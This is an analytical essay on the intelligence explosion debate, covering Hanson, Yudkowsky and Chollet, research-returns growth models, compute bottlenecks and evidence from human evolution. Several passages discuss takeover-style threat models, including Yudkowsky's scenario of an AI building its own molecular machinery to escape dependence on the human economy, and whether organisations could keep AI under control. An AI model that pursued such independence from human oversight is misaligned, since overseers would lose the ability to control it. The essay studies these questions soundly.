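The rule's estimate of the probability of heads is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Within a couple of hundred flips, it does about as well on the 73 percent coin as the rule designed for that coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it doesn't detect the pattern, which a person sees at once. So methods can be more or less general in a world like ours, and Chollet's theorem doesn't show otherwise. This doesn't establish whether a more general method would be good at finding one that is more general still.

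Yudkowsky gave his main reply to historical comparisons of this kind in December 2008, before Hanson wrote about cities. The reply was an early form of his argument that, with AI, what minds produce would in turn improve the minds. He compared this to reinvesting a bond's payments instead of just collecting them. A bond that pays m a year earns a total of mt after t years. If the owner reinvests the payments, wealth y follows dy/dt = my and grows exponentially.

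Hanson replied that growth had opened new channels for growth before, and asked how different this case would be. His city also has a closed loop, since its profits pay for better planners, and we still don't expect its growth to explode. The disagreement is therefore about how much one good idea can improve a mind compared with a city. The results with language models suggest that a mind's abilities at different tasks have more in common than Hanson's parallels imply, but they don't show that a machine could find the improvements itself.

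Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. He compares it to a box of steroids with a lid so tight that you have to be strong to open it, after which the steroids make you stronger. He also says that intelligence explosions have already happened, for instance when people invented writing and could pass on what they had learned. That example supports Hanson's side as much as his own, because writing is a technology, and if it counts as a rise in intelligence, then "intelligence" means something close to total capacity.

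### Does the source of the capacity matter?

Hanson's second argument is about why anyone should worry. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that machines better than us at science, manufacturing and strategy might destroy what we value unless someone designed them to preserve it. In his reply, reproduced in the forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, Hanson quotes their warning but replaces "machines" and "AI" with "descendants", and argues that the concern stays the same.

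Hanson begins with three long trends. Our total capacity has grown, its growth has sped up, and our values have changed faster whenever capacity grew faster. If these trends continue, people who live at least as long as before will each see more change. Someone who lives to eighty sees capacity grow 16-fold if it doubles every twenty years, and 256-fold if it doubles every ten. Older generations then have to share the world with younger ones who are much more powerful and want different things. Hanson says it matters little whether these descendants are machines or flesh, or whether their power comes from intelligence or from raw physical strength. On this account, total capacity is the quantity to watch, and an intelligence explosion is just one way to make it grow faster.

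The person who posted the reply answers that the word "descendant" proves nothing. We could call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our descendant, but we wouldn't treat either as we treat our children. Hanson would need to show that AI systems will resemble descendants in the ways that matter, and their builders may have some choice about whether they do. One commenter adds that human generations quarrel over things like which god to believe in, while an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware.

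I find the rejoinder convincing about values.

Children get both genes and culture from their parents, which limits how far values can change in one generation. Machines need not have a comparable limit, but that doesn't make intelligence the right quantity. The danger from a difference in values depends on the power behind it, and a million machines of ordinary intelligence that ran the factories would have a lot of it. Hanson also concedes that the remedy Muehlhauser and Salamon prefer, building successors with clearly specified goals, does seem to require AI. He calls this remedy "value totalitarianism" and doubts it is feasible, though he would keep it as an option.

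### Techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish "intelligence", the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technological artefacts. An accountant who gets a spreadsheet gains techne but not intelligence. Jebari and Lundborg say that human techne has improved considerably over historical time, while human intelligence has changed little.

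The distinction is useful, but Jebari and Lundborg draw a doubtful conclusion from it. Techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that if machines overtake us in techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, and that human organisations could keep AI under control.

How long machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast they improve as well as how wide the range is. Suppose the best-equipped person has a thousand times the techne of the worst-equipped, which is about ten doublings. If machine techne doubles every two years, machines need twenty years to cross the range. If it doubles every month, they need ten months. If the first doubling takes two years and each one after it takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion, they need just under four years, and widening the range from a thousandfold to a millionfold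 would add less than a day and a half. Wide variation among people therefore implies a slow transition only if machines improve slowly, and the two sides disagree about whether they will.

Go is a partial counterexample. Human players range from beginners to masters who have trained since childhood. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only by playing against itself, started from nothing and became much better than the best of them in three days. But Go has fixed rules and needs no laboratory, money or permission, so it is better evidence about intelligence than about techne.

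Techne presumably varies so much because people have unequal access to tools, and this suggests a better argument for a slow transition. A machine could acquire some tools, such as software and published knowledge, almost at once. But other tools belong to somebody or don't exist yet, and buying, stealing or building them could take a long time however clever the machine was.

### Civilisation as the problem-solver

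In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), as Yudkowsky quotes it, Chollet argues that most human intelligence is in our civilisation and not in our brains. He says that a clever person who grows up alone in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain matching power over the world. He argues that no individual could build a superhuman AI, though civilisation may do it eventually. He thinks that the AI would then be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself, and would be one more contributor to a loop of improvement that has been running for a long time. Research on cultural evolution supports part of this. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) attributes human brilliance to sharing information over generations and not to innate brainpower.

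Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more control over the world because of their knowledge and tools.

The writer Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, adds that machines already help to build better machines. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence. Its engineers design chips on computers, the new chips make those computers faster, and the faster computers take over more of the design work. Yet this feedback didn't produce runaway growth at Intel, and Naam notes that the percentage growth of Intel and Google had slowed as they got larger. This is weaker evidence of slowing technological progress than it seems, because he measures Google's growth by revenue, staff and servers.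 Those can stop growing when a company fills its market, even if its products improve as fast as ever.

Hanson makes the same comparison more broadly, telling Richard Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that any ordinary corporation is a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than any one person and can improve itself, though not very fast. He says investors already look for the places where a little money buys the most improvement, so a fund that just bought shares in the smartest companies wouldn't beat other funds.

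Hanson also cites the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improving tools were enough for a small group to race ahead of the world, this team was very well placed to do it, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks it failed because tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky attributes the failure largely to weak recursion. He argues that the team had better tools but the same brains, and that too little of what it produced fed back quickly into its own ability.

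Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that a chimpanzee also depends on its environment and is a small part of a larger system, yet this didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees. He adds that the achievements of the cleverest people don't limit what machines could achieve, because human brains differ so little. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

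Yudkowsky then offers cases in which one mind beat many. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine badly because speech carries so little information between them. AlphaGo Zero likewise surpassed humanity's accumulated knowledge of Go. These examples show that a crowd can lose to one good player, but not that the player is independent of civilisation, since Kasparov had learned from earlier players and AlphaGo Zero ran on hardware made by a global industry.

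The most useful part of the exchange is about bottlenecks. Vinding argues that even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of hardware and energy, so asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Chollet goes further, saying brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, and who can use computers but can't run new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50 times, because they would be waiting for their computers.

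That guess can be turned into a share of research time. If a fraction s of the work doesn't speed up at all and the rest goes a thousand times faster, the overall gain is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/1000)

A gain of 50 means that s is about 2 percent. If s were 20 percent, the gain would be about 5, and if s were 50 percent, the gain could never reach 2. So Yudkowsky and Vinding agree that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how large they are, and nobody in this exchange measured s.

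It could also change, because people work around bottlenecks. Yudkowsky points out that the world economy has kept growing exponentially, so every necessary input has either kept up or been replaced. He imagines an AI that can design proteins to order and use them to build its own molecular machinery, and would then hardly need the human economy. When he made a similar suggestion in 2008, Hanson answered that it assumed extreme intelligence: a week-old machine would have to turn a few mail-order proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. This fairly describes what Yudkowsky's argument requires. His economic example also helps Hanson, because the whole economy, rather than a single mind, got around those earlier shortages.

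Chollet claims that science advances only linearly. He says physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the fifty years before. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make further progress. Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent history but blames bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to find inside a single unified mind. He gives no evidence for this. If he is wrong and discoveries have become harder to make, AIs doing research would face the same difficulty.

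### What would change each side's mind

The two sides disagree about where improvement comes from, how far it spreads, and what can delay it. A faster-growing world economy would not settle the dispute, since both sides can explain it. Nor would an AI that beats every human on a long list of tests, because Hanson has never denied that machines could become that capable.

Hanson told Hanania that a sudden takeoff would require someone to find a much easier way of doing something really important. He should reconsider his view if one change to the design of an AI system brought large gains across many unrelated tasks, and the team that found it pulled steadily further ahead of better-funded rivals. A long series of small improvements that every company soon copied would support his view, even if they added up to very rapid progress.

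In 2008, Yudkowsky predicted that self-improvement would either fizzle out or take off, and thought a steady course between the two very unlikely. It would count against him if AI systems gradually took over nearly all AI research and progress continued for years at about the old percentage rate. He would then have to accept that something other than the quality of the researchers was setting the pace.

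It would count strongly against Chollet's and Vinding's arguments if AI research sped up several times over while the supply of chips, electricity and human staff stayed roughly the same, because that would show that better minds can get much more out of the same civilisation. To change their view, Jebari and Lundborg would have to see machines move quickly from the level of a poorly equipped person to that of a well-equipped one, not just in games but in work that needs physical tools and other people's cooperation.

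Hanson's argument about descendants needs a different kind of evidence because it concerns values as well as capacity. He should abandon it if AI systems' values turn out to differ from their makers' much more than children's values differ from their parents'. His critics should take it more seriously if values change only gradually from one AI system to the next, and change faster when capacity grows faster, as he says human values have done.

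## Growth models: when one explosion leads to the other

Whether self-improvement fizzles out or explodes depends on the returns to each round of improvement. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this kind of return to describe how research raises the level of technology. Several groups have since applied it to AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much a developer gets out of its chips.

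### The research equation

dA/dt = c · S^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power for the same result. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. S is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and c is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

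Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c · S^λ / A^β. Suppose λ is 1.2 and β is 1. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. But each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so it returns to its old level after 1.2 doublings of A. Doubling the number of researchers has therefore yielded 1.2 doublings of software. In general, it yields λ/β doublings, and this ratio is the returns to research, r.

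If AI systems do the research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so S rises with A. If S doubles whenever A does, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning r exceeds 1. This is the same kind of threshold as Yudkowsky's k, but researchers can at least try to estimate r from records of past research.

If β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, small differences in λ have large effects:

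| λ (equal to r here) | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling takes | Time for A to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | same as the last | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the last | 21 months | 121 months |

When λ is 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 46 months. When λ is 0.8, the total time for the doublings grows without limit, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling. The software still improves a thousandfold in ten years, so an r below 1 rules out runaway growth but allows a great deal of progress.

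Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the total comes to about 90 months instead of 46.

### Why the infinity is not a prediction

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. He thinks a hyperbolic model can still describe the early part of an S-shaped curve well, as an exponential model often does. With λ at 1.2, A grows a millionfold in about 43 months. The model could be right up to that point and wrong only about the last three months before A becomes infinite.

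It must fail partly because software can't improve for ever. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. They also note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

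Ord adds another reason A might stay finite, even if improvements never run out. The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, A stays finite at every date however large the gains are, just as a fixed manufacturing delay would keep the speed explosion finite.

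Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds A² to it. In continuous time this would be hyperbolic growth. In rounds, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. If each round takes three months, A gets that far in a year, but it will still be finite after every later round. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, A becomes infinite at a finite date even if it gains only 1 per round. So A can become infinite at a finite date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

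He describes a more plausible course in which growth speeds up while machines take over the research and shorten the rounds. Once the rounds can't get much shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, then levels off as A nears its limit. Rising growth rates therefore aren't enough to show that growth is hyperbolic. If an AI measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it still wouldn't reach infinity at a finite date.

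### What the estimates of r measure

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with much wider 90 percent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached a similar figure. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation that holds computing power constant and attributes half of recent AI progress to software. Davidson and colleagues give about even odds that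 software improvements alone would keep AI progress accelerating.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three areas, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and take 4.5 months as the first doubling time. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

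The λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast. In the standard version of the model, λ is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research differs from ordinary production here. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least repeat what it already does and make twice as many goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value, since one copy of a blueprint is enough.

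The high λ may be an artifact of the data. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of different authors who had published in each area, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Computing power also grew very fast in the same years, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. That would make the true r lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

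A may also not measure intelligence at all, since it usually measures efficiency. If the same system runs on half the computing power, a developer can run twice as many copies, but none of them is smarter than before. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. Chan and colleagues also consider better software that makes each system more capable. To fit this into the equation, they assume that capability gains increase the effective number of researchers in proportion, which they admit is questionable.

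Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run enough AI copies to equal 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Ord considers the labour explosion something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. But the best-known calculation of an "intelligence explosion" is mostly about a growing workforce, so it is closer to Hanson's total capacity than to Good's ever-smarter machines.

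### Can more thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If copies of an AI system multiply while the supply of chips stays the same, they may end up queuing for experiments. Economists describe this with a formula that combines two inputs, here research labour L and experimental computing power E. With equal weights, it is:

speed of progress = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

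The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If ρ is negative, progress needs both. In that case, with L and E both starting at 1, the speed cannot exceed 2^(1/|ρ|) however large L grows while E stays fixed. This ceiling is 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when it is −0.5 and 2 when it is −1. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about the same ceiling for a ρ of −0.2, a roughly 30-fold speed-up from an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. A modest change in ρ therefore makes a large difference to how much extra labour can speed up progress.

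Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls those findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the answer depends on how large experiments must be to be useful. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't drive an explosion. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because it makes experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

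Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller experiments. Better researchers might do this more often and design experiments that answer more questions with the same computing power.

Computing power matters for using better algorithms as well as for finding them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year for small systems and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate the dependence on computing power with an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training computing power. If T is 100 and A is 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 brings it to 10,000, but raising A further has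 no effect until T grows too. They also suggest that the difference between small and large systems may exist because developers knew more chips were coming and looked for algorithms that suit large systems. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers might look for different algorithms and find them.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether today's feedback is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. They use the term for AI systems speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training chips. Their calculation multiplies three numbers:

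- the returns to research;
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1 percent more capable;
- the percentage rise in capability when software becomes 1 percent more efficient.

The product must exceed 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and treat each point as an equal percentage increase in capability. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must raise research effort about threefold, or roughly 15 percent per point.

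The observed figure is lower, at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still unclear. Anthropic's staff have since reported that its models make them about four times as productive. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold rise over those 16 points, rather than a fourfold one.

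This result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. They also cite, however, a newer estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is included. If research effort still tripled each year, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. But research effort may have grown faster than that with the recent surge in AI coding, in which case the threshold would rise again.

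The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, two of the co-authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining which side of the threshold we are on.

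### From AI software to other technology

If the software feedback loop does take off, other technologies would speed up only to the extent that thinking was holding them back. Suppose a technology takes ten years to develop, seven of them spent thinking and three spent building, testing and waiting. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 3.7 years, a 2.7-fold speed-up. If the thinking takes no time, the project still takes three years, which is only about eight months less and a 3.3-fold speed-up overall.

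This is a version of the formula for labour and computing power, with ρ at −1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It assumes the three years are fixed. A machine that only thinks faster can't shorten them, but a smarter one might find a design that needs fewer tests, though someone would still have to build it. If the smarter machine halved the three years and also did the thinking ten times as fast, the project would take 2.2 years, a 4.5-fold speed-up.

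Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to a whole economy in 2017. In their model, production and research consist of many tasks, which machines gradually take over. When the tasks can't easily replace one another, growth depends on those that are essential and hard to improve. Suppose all tasks take the same time and must be done one after another, and machines do some of them instantly. Most of the gain then comes from automating the last few tasks, because the process is twice as fast at 50 percent automation, ten times as fast at 90 percent and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent.

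Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later called such tasks "weak links". Even if rapidly improving machines do most of the work, the tasks left to people hold back output, so growth accelerates slowly. An explosion is still possible if automation keeps reaching the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, overcome these bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.

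AI systems might also improve mainly at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The condition for runaway growth in software involves only the narrow ones, which they expect to include skill at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and parts of mathematics. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them, and a lack of data about messier work could prevent this. AI could then keep getting better at AI research while medicine, construction and energy changed at nearly their old pace.

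The same thing could happen within AI research, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total only halves. Progress on that process could look explosive while overall efficiency no more than doubled.

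### Faster growth without smarter minds

Economic growth can also accelerate without any rise in intelligence, as in Hanson's 1998 model of copied workers, which Yudkowsky contrasted with an intelligence explosion. In the model, owners can freely turn capital into skilled labour by buying computers that run the copies. This removes a limit that has always applied to ordinary investment, which is that each new machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. A firm that can buy workers as easily as machines can double both and double its output.

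As an invented example, suppose a copied worker and its equipment cost $30,000 and earn $60,000 a year after running costs. If the owners reinvest half of these earnings, each worker pays for another one every year, and the workforce doubles annually. If cheaper computers halved the initial cost, the workforce would triple each year. Once the copies exist, this growth requires no new inventions. It is exponential, not hyperbolic, but it would still be many times as fast as growth today.

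Research could also make the percentage growth rate rise. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, reports that standard models in which research drives growth generally produce explosive growth once investment can increase the supply of labour. Some of the extra workers do research, which raises the level of technology, so doubling workers and machines more than doubles output. The review considers this a relatively strong argument because the same models explain past growth fairly well. But the argument applies only to AI that can readily replace human workers. If some essential work still needs people, the weak links slow this kind of growth too.

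Economic growth can in turn raise intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI increases output, the output pays for more chips, and the chips make AI more capable. The loop can work even if algorithms stop improving. It can also run through a single AI company's revenue, so it might speed up AI progress well before it visibly affected the whole economy.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

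Davidson and colleagues combine these loops into three types of explosion. Each type includes the automation required for the ones above it in the table. The last column shows how much further the added loop could raise effective computing power (computing power adjusted for software quality) before reaching physical limits.

| Type | What AI must automate | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Added room for growth |
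|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Work on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10^13-fold |
| AI-technology | Also the design of chips and chip-making tools | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | About 75% | A further 10^6-fold |
| Full-stack | Also mining, construction and chip production | Years to build chip factories | About 90% | A further 10^5-fold on Earth |

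The chances are the authors' own judgements. They apply once AI has fully automated the work, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The chances are higher further down the table because more kinds of improvement reinforce each other, and because the evidence on returns is better for hardware. Historically, each doubling of research inputs in chip technology has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Those inputs include spending on equipment as well as researchers, so the return to thinking alone must be lower.

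The longer delays make the wider explosions less sudden and change the relation between intelligence and technology. In a software explosion, AI could become far more capable while most of the physical world stayed as it was. Other technologies would follow at a pace that depended on their own bottlenecks. In a full-stack explosion, AI progress depends on more mines, power plants and factories, so industrial growth helps cause the rise in intelligence. Davidson and colleagues think the software loop will probably start first because it needs no physical work and has the shortest delays. If it is too weak to keep accelerating, the slower loops could still accelerate later.

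*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, extends the idea from chips to all physical production. If robots can build more robots along with the factories, tools and power supplies they need, then twice as many robots can build twice as many in the same time. Production would then grow exponentially even if designs never improved, so the basic argument doesn't depend on the returns to research. Better robots would make each doubling faster. Scarce raw materials could make it slower, because each new robot would be harder to build than the last. Davidson and colleagues reply that when materials have become scarce in the past, innovation has more than made up for it.

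## Evidence from human evolution and culture

Growth models need an estimate of how strongly better minds speed up improvement, which is hard to find because we know of only one species that became technological. Over about three million years, our ancestors went from ape-sized brains and perhaps a few chipped stones to modern brains and nuclear power. This history favours intelligence as the quantity to watch if better brains produced most of this change directly, but total capacity if brains mattered mainly because they let people accumulate knowledge.

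### Brains first, most technology much later

| Years ago | Typical brain volume | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 450 cm³ (*Australopithecus afarensis*) | Perhaps the first chipped stones |
| 1.7 million | 850 cm³ (early *Homo erectus*) | Hand axes |
| 300,000 | 1,350 cm³ (early *Homo sapiens*) | Stone points on handles, regular use of fire |
| 12,000 | About the same | Farming |
| 5,000 | About the same | Writing |
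| 250 | About the same | Steam-powered industry |

The volumes are rough averages; for comparison, a chimpanzee's brain is about 390 cm³. Brain volume tripled between the first row and the third, while tools improved so slowly that hand axes kept nearly the same form for over a million years. Nearly everything we now call technology came after brain volume stopped rising. People have had brains of modern size for about 300,000 years, and nobody farmed for about the first 96 percent of that time.

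The brain's wiring may have kept changing in ways that its volume doesn't show. Skulls took on their modern rounded shape only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. But people began to farm independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years of each other, although their ancestors had lived apart for much longer. A late improvement in the brain is therefore a poor explanation for farming. The warmer, steadier climate after the last ice age is a better one because it affected all of these populations.

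### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils

Yudkowsky draws his conclusions mainly from the period when brains were growing. He argues against the claim that each further step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. By his figures, our brains are only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and getting from *Australopithecus* to us didn't take a hundredfold increase. He thinks most of the gain came from better wiring. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, human intelligence would probably have evolved much faster.

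Yudkowsky also argues that the gains weren't running out. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If extra thinking is worth little, later generations should evolve smaller brains and use less energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so he argues that better wiring must have made it more worthwhile to add brain tissue. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky admits that his argument shows the direction of the effect but gives hardly any idea of its size.

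He then asks how much natural selection each step took. Starting about five million years ago, he counts 3.2 million years to reach *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to reach us. If improvements had become ten times as hard to find, the second step should have been much the longer one. The obvious reply is that selection for intelligence probably became far stronger, so the shorter period may have contained more of it. Yudkowsky accepts this, but answers with two results from population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage s, so that they leave 1 + s surviving offspring for every one that others leave, then in a population of N:

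chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

In a population of 10,000, a mutation that gives a 1 percent advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and takes about 1,840 generations to do so, or 46,000 years at 25 years per generation. A mutation that gives a 0.1 percent advantage has a 0.2 percent chance and takes about 460,000 years. If the advantage from each mutation had shrunk a lot, evolution would have almost stopped.

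This limits how small the gains in survival and reproduction can have been, but not how small the gains in thinking were. Yudkowsky mentions that being slightly cleverer could bring a disproportionately large reproductive advantage if everyone prefers the cleverest mate. Culture could have the same effect. In a group that already knows how to make fire and poison arrows, a slightly better learner gains much more than the same child would in a group without that knowledge. Selection for better brains could then stay strong even as each improvement in the brain got smaller.

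Yudkowsky adds that if returns had diminished steeply, rival species should have nearly caught up with ours, yet only one species dominates. But our species had rivals until about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthals, as he notes, may have had larger brains than ours, and for a long time their tools were comparable to ours.

### Knowledge that nobody worked out

The cumulative-culture reading better fits the later part of the record, when technology grew but brain volume didn't. On this reading, people became powerful by copying useful practices and adding to them, until they could do things that no individual could have invented.

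The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of manioc, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. Some Amazonian peoples grate it, wash it, boil the liquid and leave the rest to stand for days before they bake and eat it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites his observation that they clearly don't understand the reasons for several of these steps. They could hardly learn the reasons from experience, because low doses of cyanide may take years to cause visible harm. Even an intelligent cook who skipped the steps that seemed useless, to save work, would slowly poison the family.

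The same article objects that copying without understanding works only as long as the situation stays the same. If the original materials run out, or the old tool has to do a new job, knowing why the method worked often helps. This is a fair objection to Henrich's example, because cultures had to adapt to many new places, and some of that adapting presumably took thought.

Vinding plays down the brain more than most, calling its part in our rise quite modest compared with the credit it gets. He also lists upright walking, vocal cords and nimble hands, and notes that a competent head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. This shows that the other parts are necessary, but he agrees that the brain is too. Chimpanzees have capable hands and live in groups, yet they have accumulated very little. So the brain contributed something important, which might have been better reasoning,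 better copying or both.

### Toddlers and apes

If human brains are better at thinking in general, young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task. If they are specialised for learning from other people, children should at first be ahead only on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards and comparing quantities. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

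| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, even though a child of that age already has a brain nearly three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Herrmann and colleagues take this as evidence against a general advantage in intelligence. But they also note that the children did better on the three cause-and-effect tasks that didn't involve actively using a tool. Humans may therefore be specialised for reasoning about hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions, which would look more like intelligence in the ordinary sense.

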